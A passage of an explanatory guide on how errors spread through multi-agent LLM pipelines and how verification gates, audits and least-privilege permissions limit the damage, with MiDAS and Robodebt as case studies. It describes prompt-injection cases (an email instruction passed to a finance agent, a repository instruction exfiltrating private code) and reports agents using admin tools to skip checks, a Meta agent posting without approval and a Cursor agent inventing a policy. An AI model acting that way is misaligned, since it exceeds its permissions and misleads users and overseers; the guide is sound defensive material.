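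The near-total spread also depends on how they planted the claim. They put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's system instructions, which agents are expected to trust. When they instead sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result. The main exception was one framework on calculation tasks, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. The same claim presented as company policy succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The fitted values are therefore a poor guide to how far an ordinary misreading will spread. They do give good reason to check anything that later steps will treat as an instruction.

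How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In two star-shaped systems, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 10% to 16% of them. Xie and colleagues add that more false material has accumulated by the time of a late correction. That is true almost by definition, since they counted the rounds the error had affected before the correction, and it doesn't show that agents resist correction more strongly later.

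Loops can also make an error last. A claim written to shared memory reaches every agent that later reads it, including in future runs. Singh and Pawar therefore recommend a gate before each memory write and at each point where parallel branches merge, although they tested only a linear chain. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about merging. They planted faults in more than 100 pipelines and found that steps with more inputs were more likely to pass on or enlarge an error. The number of steps that read a step's output made little difference.

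### A defence between the agents

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that checks messages between agents without changing the layout. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. The operator chooses what happens to uncertain claims. The fast mode passes them on with a warning label, the balanced mode investigates only those from influential agents such as managers, and the strict mode investigates all of them.

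| Defence | Runs ending without the false claim | Runs that also produced a usable result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent checks its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| A guard on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

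Tokens are the units of text that the models process, so the number used roughly tracks cost. The strict mode costs 2.7 times as much as the fast mode and gives 5 points more protection. A defence can appear to work by stopping the job, as in the last two rows, where both defences kept the false claim out of most results but seldom left anything usable.

Another test removed parts of the defence. When the defence detected the false claim but did not block it, only 3.1% of runs ended without the claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and this version used the most tokens of any tested. A warning therefore does little if the message stays in circulation. The main results probably overstate somewhat how well the defence works, because it checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the team had built. The defence was also less reliable in one star-shaped system, LangGraph, where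 the fast mode kept the claim out in only 58.3% of runs when the attacker presented it as company policy.

### Where to look for errors first

Several studies suggest that the early steps are an important source of errors. In Barrak's experiments, GPT-4o made a wrong first proposal on 40.5% of the exam questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 7.4%, so it makes sense to use the more accurate model at the start. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

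These figures cover only failed runs. A run in which a later agent repaired an early mistake would not be in the collection, so the study can't show that early errors usually survive. Its method also favours early steps, because the annotators, which were instances of the language model Claude, looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end. The finding about unused evidence is more helpful, since it suggests that a gate could often work with information the pipeline already has.

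Ro and colleagues disagree with Singh and Pawar about whether to prioritize checking the final step. When Ro and colleagues planted faults in each step and reran the rest of the pipeline, errors in the last step did the most damage, followed by errors in the first. Later steps often corrected errors introduced in between. Ro and colleagues therefore recommend checking the last step first. Singh and Pawar recommend starting with the first handoff and consider the third gate a waste of money where resources are limited.

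Ro and colleagues measured how much damage an error does, and an error in the last step has no later step to correct it. Singh and Pawar measured how many errors a gate detects. Their third gate had to find numerical errors from earlier steps in finished prose, and it came before the last agent, so it could not have caught that agent's errors. A builder has to consider both how much damage an error does and how likely it is to be detected.

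### Placing gates on a limited budget

The following procedure combines the two measurements. It needs a test copy of the pipeline with fake money and data.

1. **Shorten the chain.** Remove steps that one model could handle, and pass important values as labelled fields with their units. In the refund pipeline, every later step should also receive the order number so that it can look up the price itself.

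2. **Mark the points of no return.** These include payments, messages to customers, writes to shared memory, and any step that turns checkable figures into prose on which people will act. A gate has to come before such a point to prevent the harm. Ro and colleagues save time by letting later steps run while a check is still in progress and undoing them if it fails, but this would be unsafe for a refund, because the money would already have gone.

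3. **Plant errors in every step.** Change one output at a time, let the rest of the pipeline run, and record how often the error causes harm. Thirty planted errors per step give a rough estimate, accurate to within about 18 percentage points. They should include small errors and errors with a shared cause, such as a missing unit.

4. **Calculate what each gate would save.** The daily saving is roughly the number of errors per day, times the share that would cause harm, times the loss from each, times the share that the gate catches. The refund agent makes 10 errors a day that cost $3,960 each. If a gate before the payment compares the amount with the order's price and catches nine in ten, it saves $35,640 a day. The same gate after the payment would prevent none of those losses, although it could reveal the fault sooner.

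5. **Subtract the cost of the gate.** Ro and colleagues found that a single model-based check could cost up to 53 times as much as the step it checked. False alarms cost money too. If the gate wrongly stops 1 in 100 correct refunds, about 20 customers a day will have to wait, and roughly two-thirds of the refunds it stops will be correct.

6. **Install the best gate and test the others again.** Each new candidate should face only the errors that got past the gates already in place. A second gate that catches nine in ten errors on its own might seem to save another $3,564 a day. If it overlaps with the first as much as the gates in the financial pipeline did, it will save about $240, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

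7. **Make every rejection binding.** *VReAct* (2026) describes checks that sit outside the agent's loop and that the agent can't ignore. After a fixed number of rejections, the system stops and names the check that failed instead of producing a worse answer. It also has to stop when a step returns nothing. In 26 of the 58 runs of one system in their source collection, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that a content filter had crashed the lead agent and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

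## Checking how the business process multiplies an error

Gates stop errors inside the pipeline. Once an output leaves the pipeline, other people and departments act on it, and the organisation can turn a small mistake into a large one even when every program works as intended.

Suppose the mail-order company's fraud team closes any account that has received more than $1,000 in refunds, which seems reasonable when the average refund is $40. The refund agent mistakenly pays out $4,000 ten times a day, and the bookkeeping program records each payment as an ordinary refund. If every payment goes to a different customer, the company wrongly closes 300 accounts in 30 days.

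The fraud team takes the number from the accounts and has no reason to doubt it. A customer who complains has to prove they did nothing wrong, and the clerk handling the complaint looks at the same accounts, where the $4,000 refund seems to confirm the accusation. If the clerk reopens the customer's account anyway, nobody tells the people who run the agent. Most customers will probably shop elsewhere instead of complaining. If 30 of the 300 complain and all of them win, the fraud team may conclude that it was right about the other 270.

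The fraud team could avoid this by checking the order's price before closing an account. A $4,000 refund on a $40 order suggests the company made a mistake, so the team should leave the account open and alert whoever runs the agent. This would prevent all 300 closures and reveal the cents error on the first day.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Two government systems from the 2010s caused this kind of harm on a much larger scale. Both predate the use of language models in such work. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the first, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. It followed fixed decision rules, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020).

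When an employer's records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. It issued a finding of intentional fraud against anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It did the same to anyone who ticked certain answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. MiDAS could not determine intent. It also estimated weekly income by averaging a quarter's earnings, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* (2018), so someone who worked for one month and claimed benefits for the next two could appear to have earned money in all three.

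A fraud finding brought a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could take part of the person's wages. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits in 2013. In 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She says she did not see it, and she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. A failure to reply is poor evidence of fraud when many recipients have no reason to expect the questions.

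Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers fraud accusations against 49,910 people between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases. In most of the reversed cases, the agency says, the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. For those people, the error turned an ordinary repayment into a bill of up to five times the overpayment.

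The same court's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how most of the staff who handled these findings had no way to question them. The head of the collections unit testified that she had no power to stop a collection. Her staff told callers with questions about a finding to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. The bankruptcy unit prepared files so that state lawyers could oppose the cancellation of a claimant's debt. It had no procedure to check whether the fraud finding was valid, and its manager did not know that software was making such findings.

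People with more authority also failed to act. The head of the policy group, a lawyer, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody had followed his advice. Another manager testified that the two of them had investigated a possible tendency to treat every overpayment as fraud and had found none. The agency did not follow consultants' advice to have an examiner review the software's proposed decisions. Staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered it too harsh on claimants. The same consultants wanted the agency to change that culture, though the hesitation may have been one of its better safeguards.

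The appeals were also a visible warning. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes an appeals backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The backlog began growing before MiDAS started, so the software can't explain all of it. But the audit also found that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases, which should have prompted someone to check the decisions that nobody appealed.

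Around August 2015, staff told the agency's director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic findings switched off. In November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that those findings violated federal rules. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that a settlement required the agency to keep its new practices. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

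Switching off the software did not cancel its earlier findings. The state kept taking one claimant's wages until July 2016, and in January 2017 the agency opposed Cahoo's bankruptcy because of her 2015 fraud finding. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed about 40,000 workers to sue for damages (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022). But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court granted two of the agency's supervisors immunity without deciding whether the notices were constitutional.

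### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaging over an even longer period. It was meant to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on spreading a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that this assumes stable earnings, which are unlikely for people with irregular work and especially for students, because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

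For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in six months of work and then claim benefits for six months with no income. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight of the year, including those in which the student earned nothing. The benefits for those fortnights look too high, so the student appears to owe money. The average is calculated correctly, but the student's entitlement depends on what they earned while claiming.

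From July 2015 to November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Someone challenging a debt from 2010–11 might have needed payslips that were at least five years old. The department could use averaging without any payslips, so claiming a debt took far less effort than disproving it.

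Some people disproved their debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the administrative appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in many decisions and that several oversight bodies held inquiries, yet the scheme continued. The rulings helped those who had appealed, but income averaging kept producing the same kind of debt for others.

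Part of the explanation is that the government stood to gain from the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, records that the minister for social services had put the scheme forward as a budget measure. Officials who questioned the averaging would therefore have been questioning savings the government expected. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that her report also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the information commissioner, so the failure extended to outside bodies that people might have relied on to correct it.

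The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court challenge that one woman's debt was unlawful. That concession undermined every debt calculated the same way, which the individual tribunal decisions had not done.

### People who act on a language model's output

A language model without permission to act can also cause harm through people who follow its advice. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent posted its answer publicly without getting approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the incident at its second-highest severity level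 and said nobody had mishandled user data.

The employee knew that the answer came from a bot, and a note below it said so. A label therefore isn't enough if the reader still believes the content. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company and so has a commercial interest, told ITPro that the agent did not need privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. In effect, the agent acted with the employee's permissions because the employee followed its advice. A hazard analysis that covers only the agent's own tools would miss this, so the builder also has to list the people who read the agent's output and what they can change.

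Information Age's *Meta, AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue* reports that Meta responded by saying engineers should stay sceptical of advice from agents. That is sensible, but it depends on each engineer remembering to be sceptical every time. An automatic check for changes that widen access to data would work whether the bad advice came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual.

Another case, from 2025, is a A$440,000 report by the consulting firm Deloitte for an Australian government department. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, produced with the help of GPT-4o. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. Anyone could have checked the references, but a finished report from a large firm gives readers the impression that someone has already checked them.

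In the same year, customers of the code editor Cursor asked its support service about a login fault. An AI agent signing itself "Sam" attributed the fault to a policy allowing only one device per customer. No such policy existed, but the answer came from the company's support channel, so customers took it as official, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Customers who doubt a company's policy would normally ask its support service, which in this case was the source of the error.

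In 152 of the 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In the Agent Incident Registry, 31 of the 36 records in which a person acted on a system's output involved real harm. Both figures cover only incidents, so they don't measure how often systems fail.

### Comparing automation with the manual process

A company might object that people made mistakes before it automated anything. Meta's spokesperson pointed out that a human could have posted the same bad advice. The objection is fair, and a good answer has to compare the human and automated processes on error rate, scale and ease of correction.

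Suppose that clerks used to handle the mail-order company's refunds and got 2% of them wrong, four times the agent's rate. Customers and colleagues noticed those mistakes, and the company corrected them after two days on average. The agent's mistakes last 30 days. The number of people living with an uncorrected error at any time is roughly:

> people affected = errors per day × average days until correction

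| | Clerks | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors a day | 40 | 10 |
| Average days until correction | 2 | 30 |
| People affected at any time, after the first month | 80 | 300 |

Although the agent is four times as accurate as the clerks, it leaves nearly four times as many people with an uncorrected error. If the company corrected the agent's errors within two days, only 20 people would be affected at any time, and the agent would be better than the clerks. The company should also compare how bad the errors are, since a clerk's slip of a few dollars matters less than a closed account.

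To compare error rates, the company could give the clerks and the agent the same 2,000 old requests and have someone mark the answers without knowing who gave them. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would make about ten mistakes, although any number from about 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. A test of this size could therefore distinguish the agent's error rate from the clerks', but not from that of a slightly better agent.

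The scale of harm also depends on whether mistakes share a cause. A programmer who reverses the logic of an access check normally breaks one app. When Lovable's coding agent made this mistake, more than 170 apps were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

MiDAS allows a partial comparison between fraud findings made by software alone and those that also involved people. The agency later reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed findings that the software had made alone. It reversed 44% of the 22,589 in which the software had started the case and then referred it to an investigator. The investigators may have reduced errors, but the cases referred to them may also have been different from the start. Even 44% is far too high a reversal rate for accusations of fraud.

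It also doesn't measure the old manual process, because the software had started all of these cases and staff could be applying the same decision rules. After the agency returned fraud decisions to its employees, a lawyer for claimants told Metro Times that many of the abusive standards were still in use. An employee who applies a bad rule will reach the same wrong result as the software, and reviewers may also approve cases by habit. So adding people to the process does little unless they are free to disagree with the rule and have evidence that the software didn't use.

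What counts as an error can also change the comparison. Bridge Michigan says the 40,000 people MiDAS flagged had made valid claims, while the agency says most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid. If the agency is right, MiDAS was much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. A system accurate enough to start an enquiry can still be far too inaccurate to impose a penalty.

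Automation has one advantage when errors need correcting. Once the mail-order company finds the cents error, a single search can list every refund larger than its order and every account that the fraud team closed because of such a refund. If 20 clerks had each made different mistakes, someone would have to find them one by one. But the search works only if the company has recorded which decisions relied on the agent's output. Michigan took about two years to complete its review after switching off the automatic findings.

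### Questions for an auditor

An auditor who looks only at the model's accuracy will miss most of these problems. The following questions cover the process around it:

| Subject | What to ask | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | How many people could one wrong rule affect before someone checks a sample of its decisions? | Nobody knows how many decisions the system makes in a month |
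| Reuse | Who else uses this output, do they know where it came from, and do corrections reach them? | Other departments see a bare result with no source |
| Appeal | What does the affected person have to prove, how long do they have, and what evidence does the reviewer see? | Silence counts as an admission, or the reviewer sees only the disputed record |
| Incentives | Who benefits when a decision wrongly goes against someone? | A team counts wrong decisions towards its savings target |
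| Feedback | Who receives complaints, and can that person pause the process or change the rule? | Staff correct single cases but nobody counts the reasons |

The question about incentives is easy to overlook because nobody has to be dishonest for incentives to cause harm. If the fraud team's target is to reduce refund abuse, 300 extra closed accounts make the month look successful. The legal scholar Gilman criticises a "fraud-first presumption" in government systems, and a company can adopt the same presumption by measuring how much abuse it finds but not how many honest customers it accuses.

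Interviews alone won't answer these questions, because the managers of a failing process may believe it works. The director of Michigan's unemployment agency testified that she had been unaware of any issues with MiDAS apart from an occasional hiccup. An auditor can learn more by planting a $4,000 refund in a test copy of the company's systems and following it through every department until someone stops it. The auditor should then have a colleague pose as the customer, dispute the closed account and record who learns about the error.

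Checking a small random sample of real decisions is also useful, particularly decisions that nobody has appealed. In Michigan, the later review overturned 70% of such findings. If an auditor had picked ten at random in 2014 and investigated each as thoroughly as that review did, the chance of finding nothing wrong would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

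## Limiting what the system is permitted to do

The mail-order company's fraud team wrongly closed 300 accounts because the refund agent had permission to pay $4,000 for a $40 kettle. The company can make such payments impossible, as well as having the fraud team learn to spot them. The builder first has to find out everything the agent can do, which is usually more than anyone intended.

### Listing what the agent can reach

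*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can carry out on any resource, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. The agent's instructions are a poor guide to that authority because they describe only what someone wants it to do.

To find out what an agent can do, the builder can start with the credentials that the harness holds, then sign in with the agent's own account and search its files and settings for others the agent could find. The builder should try each credential in a test copy of the system, because it may permit more than its intended use, as the token PocketOS created for web domains did. Finally, the builder has to trace the connections between services. For example, an agent can make payments if it can edit a list of payments that another program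 sends each night.

For the refund agent, the search might produce this list:

| Credential | Purpose | What it allows | Worst single action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment key | Refunding orders | Paying any amount to anyone | Emptying the payment account |
| Order database login | Looking up one order | Reading and changing every order | Deleting all the orders |
| Backup password, left in a settings file | Making nightly copies of the database | Reading and deleting the copies | Deleting the only copies |

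The database login also affects payments. If the agent can change an order's price, a program that compares refunds with prices offers little protection.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. With an older type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can open, and 16 of those tools can make changes. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A user with 50 repositories has therefore granted about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository for a task that needs two. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

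Excess permissions are common in ordinary software too. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. An unused permission isn't always unnecessary, since a company may need to restore a backup only once in five years. But a person or a separate program can hold the permission to restore backups, rather than an AI agent that answers customer complaints.

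The list should also record which outside material each agent reads, which other agents it can start and who is responsible for it, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The paper also warns about "shadow agents", which employees set up without telling anyone, so they appear on no list. Strict registration rules can make this problem worse because people may avoid them, so registering an agent has to be easy.

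### Estimating the blast radius

The blast radius follows from the inventory. If A is the set of operations the agent can carry out, and L(a) is the largest loss that a single use of operation a could cause, then:

> blast radius = the maximum of L(a) over all a in A

For the payment key, L(a) is the balance of the payment account. If the company keeps a week's refunds there, L(a) is $560,000, about 140 times the loss from a typical error. For the database login, the company would have to estimate how many days of trading it would lose if every order disappeared.

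Assessing each operation separately can understate the damage an agent could do. A company with good backups can recover from a deleted database in a few hours, but if the agent can also delete the backups, the orders could be lost for good. An agent that can read customers' addresses can do more harm if it can also send messages to strangers. The builder should therefore check, for each pair of permissions, whether one would make a mistake with the other harder to undo.

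This estimate doesn't show how likely the worst action is, but it helps the builder decide where to start. Here the place to start is probably the payment key, because one misplaced digit is enough to cause a wrong payment.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Zhang, Su and colleagues apply several of these principles to agents in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025). Complete mediation means the system checks every access an agent attempts, not only the first. Psychological acceptability means a safeguard must not make people's work much harder, because otherwise they will switch it off.

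Least privilege also limits the harm from a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its authority for someone else's purpose. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988.

Surapani and colleagues show how this problem could arise with agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service sends the money. The service can check which program sent the request, but has no way to detect that it originated in a stranger's email.

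A confused deputy can also do harm when nobody intends it. Suppose a customer mistypes an order number and asks for a refund on a stranger's $300 coffee machine. The agent can refund any order, so it pays the customer $300 they have no right to.

The company can prevent this by tying the permission to the request. The harness would check which orders belong to the signed-in customer and give the agent a code that can refund only those. The agent would then have no general authority to issue refunds that anyone could misuse. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that works this way from the user's request through to the final service, so a builder would have to add it.

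### The five levels at which permissions can be narrowed

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels of least privilege. The refund agent could have a rule at each:

| Level | Question | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools can the agent see? | Order lookup and refunds, but no general money transfers |
| Step | Does the current step need this tool? | No refund until the agent has looked up the order |
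| Arguments | Which values can the agent enter? | The customer's own order, no more than the price paid, to the original card |
| Data | How much does the tool return? | The item, date and price, but no address or card number |
| Delegation | What does a sub-agent inherit? | A sub-agent that translates complaints can't make refunds |

Only the rule on arguments reliably stops the cents error, because the agent needs the refund tool at that step. The rule's price limit works like the price check from the hazard analysis and prevents the entire daily loss of $39,600, even though the model misreads as many prices as before. The harness can include the correct maximum in its refusal so that the agent can retry with $40. At worst, ten customers a day wait for a person to handle their refunds.

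A fixed limit would work less well. If the payment key allowed refunds of at most $100, the payment service would reject the $4,000 refund, but the same error would still refund $90 for a 90-cent spare part.

The other levels deal with different errors. A rule on delegation would have stopped the invoice payment, because the finance agent would have received only read permission. Limiting the data also makes an attack less rewarding. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa adopt a rule that no agent may, in a single session, process untrusted input, access sensitive data and be able to send something out or change something. The refund agent already meets two of these conditions, because it reads strangers' messages and sends money. It would meet the third if the lookup tool also returned addresses and card numbers.

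The builder also has to decide where each check runs. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check in the service that carries out the action is harder to bypass but often receives only a valid credential. The company could use both for the price rule. A check in the harness can identify the order the customer is complaining about. If the payment service offers a key that can only return earlier payments, it would enforce the limit on every program that uses the key.

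### What agents do when a more powerful tool is available

Some builders leave powerful tools available and trust the agent to use them only when it has to. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary and three are more powerful, such as one that writes directly to a company's database and skips the usual checks.

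Six of the 11 agents used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These rates include choices made after an ordinary tool had failed. The first call to each ordinary tool always failed with a temporary error, such as an unavailable server, and a second call would have worked. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool 5 times before trying any ordinary one, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two. In one task, Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. When the enrolment service was temporarily unavailable, the agent switched to an administrator's tool that forced the entry through without the usual checks.

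The refund agent could react the same way. If the refund tool timed out and the agent also had a general transfer tool, it might send the money as a transfer, which the price rule wouldn't cover.

Yang and colleagues tried to change this behaviour with instructions and training. Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before switching helped, but less after failures. Extra training on similar tasks lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of the behaviour from 64.9% to 27.0%. Because those tasks had the same design as the test, the improvement might be smaller with real tools.

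General safety training did not have the same benefit. Qwen2.5-7B learned to refuse most harmful requests, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because a request to enroll a student is harmless, and the harm comes from how the agent carries it out.

Telling the agent how powerful each tool is would take less work. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and added a label to each tool's description. The label showed whether the tool could read, write or administer, and gave its power as a score from 1 to 10.

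The labels lowered the benchmark's rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was already low. Qwen3.5-397B's rate, for example, fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels of the same format that gave each tool's response time had no such effect, so the information about privilege caused the reduction.

However, the benchmark doesn't count an agent's use of a powerful tool after it has tried all three ordinary ones, even though a simple retry would still have worked. With the labels, many agents tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. DeepSeek-v3.2's counted rate fell from 18.6% to 5.7%, but the share of tasks in which it used a powerful tool at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%.

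Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and retry first worked better:

| Model | Used a powerful tool: no guidance | Used a powerful tool: label and instruction | Finished without one: no guidance | Finished without one: label and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 67.5% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
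| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 63.4% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Claude finished few tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A company may prefer this to an agent that uses administrator rights to finish the job. Llama's low rates are less reassuring because it often called tools that did not exist after an error.

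When no tool failed, the two Qwen3 models used a powerful tool in only 8% and 6% of tasks, so most of their unnecessary choices of powerful tools were reactions to errors. The rates depend heavily on the setup. Llama scored 12.9% on the benchmark's own measure without guidance, compared with 55.9% in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

Even with both forms of guidance, five of the eight models used a powerful tool in more than a third of the tasks. Most of these models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may do better. But a company that removes the powerful tools doesn't have to rely on the agent not to use them. The mail-order company, for example, doesn't need a general transfer tool to refund a customer for a kettle.

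### Fixed, task-based and step-by-step permissions

A company can set an agent's permissions once, reset them for each task, or grant them one step at a time. Fixed permissions are the simplest. The company decides what the agent's job requires and issues credentials that allow nothing else.

With task-based permissions, a program reads the user's request and determines which operations the request requires. A request to summarise one repository's issues would produce permission to read those issues. However, the program may misinterpret the request. Surapani and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can influence the request may obtain broader permissions.

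Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a step-by-step design that hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted source has authorised its use, for example by confirming an email's recipient. They built 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful too early, and they added malicious instructions to the material the agent read.

In tests with seven models, those instructions led to a risky call in 25% of trials when the system showed agents whichever tool would advance the task. When the system also required authorisation, the instructions led to no risky calls, and the agents still completed every task that needed a risky tool.

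Both results follow from the design. A quarter of the tasks contained a shortcut that made the risky tool available too early, and no agent can call a tool that the harness won't run. The experiment therefore shows that the method works as intended on tasks built for it, but not how well it would suit a real company's tools. The protection also fails if an attacker can fake the authorisation.

With one poorly chosen setting, the same design blocked half of the legitimate tasks that needed a risky tool. The working version used about 17% more tokens than the version without authorisation, because it sometimes added a confirmation step. The design also doesn't check the values an agent enters, so once the refund tool became available, the agent could still request $4,000. The company would need the price rule as well.

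Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed criteria for evaluating such designs, and would measure false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. The following comparison is therefore a rough judgement:

| | Fixed | Task-based | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Actions outside the agent's job | Also actions outside the current task | Also actions taken before they are needed |
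| False refusals | Rare until the job changes | When the program misunderstands the task | When the rules omit a legitimate step |
| Delay | Almost none | Mostly at the start of each task | A little at every step |
| Burden on users | Someone has to update the settings | Users may have to correct the permissions | Users may have to confirm risky steps |

Fixed permissions suit the refund agent because its job is nearly the same every day. A step-level rule requiring it to look up the order before issuing a refund would add little delay. Task-based permissions would add work without much benefit, since every task is a refund.

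Any design that grants permissions during a task also has to withdraw them. *CreepScope* (2026) points out that a system can check every call correctly and still leave a permission open after the agent has finished with it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose permissions that expire automatically and that an agent can return early. In their invented example, an agent repairing software has write access for 6 minutes instead of 20. They have not tested the idea with a real agent. An expiry time limits how long an agent can misuse a permission, but it may not prevent the harm because, as they acknowledge, data can leak within seconds.

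### Why general-purpose agents are hard to narrow

The maker of a phone app knows what the app is for and can choose its permissions in advance. Reviewers can also read the app's code to check whether it needs those permissions. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that neither is possible for a general-purpose agent, because its task comes from the user's latest message and it works out the steps as it goes.

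In one example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on an issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, so the agent should lose its permission to write. The system could start a new session with new permissions, but the agent would forget its earlier work. If the session continues, the system has to choose new permissions while the agent's context may already contain an attacker's text.

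A task can also grow for good reasons. While summarising the issue, the agent might find that it depends on another one and read that too. A helpful assistant would do this, but an attacker could use a similar reference to lead the agent somewhere harmful. The system has to judge where the new instruction came from and how far it extends the original task, and both are hard to do automatically.

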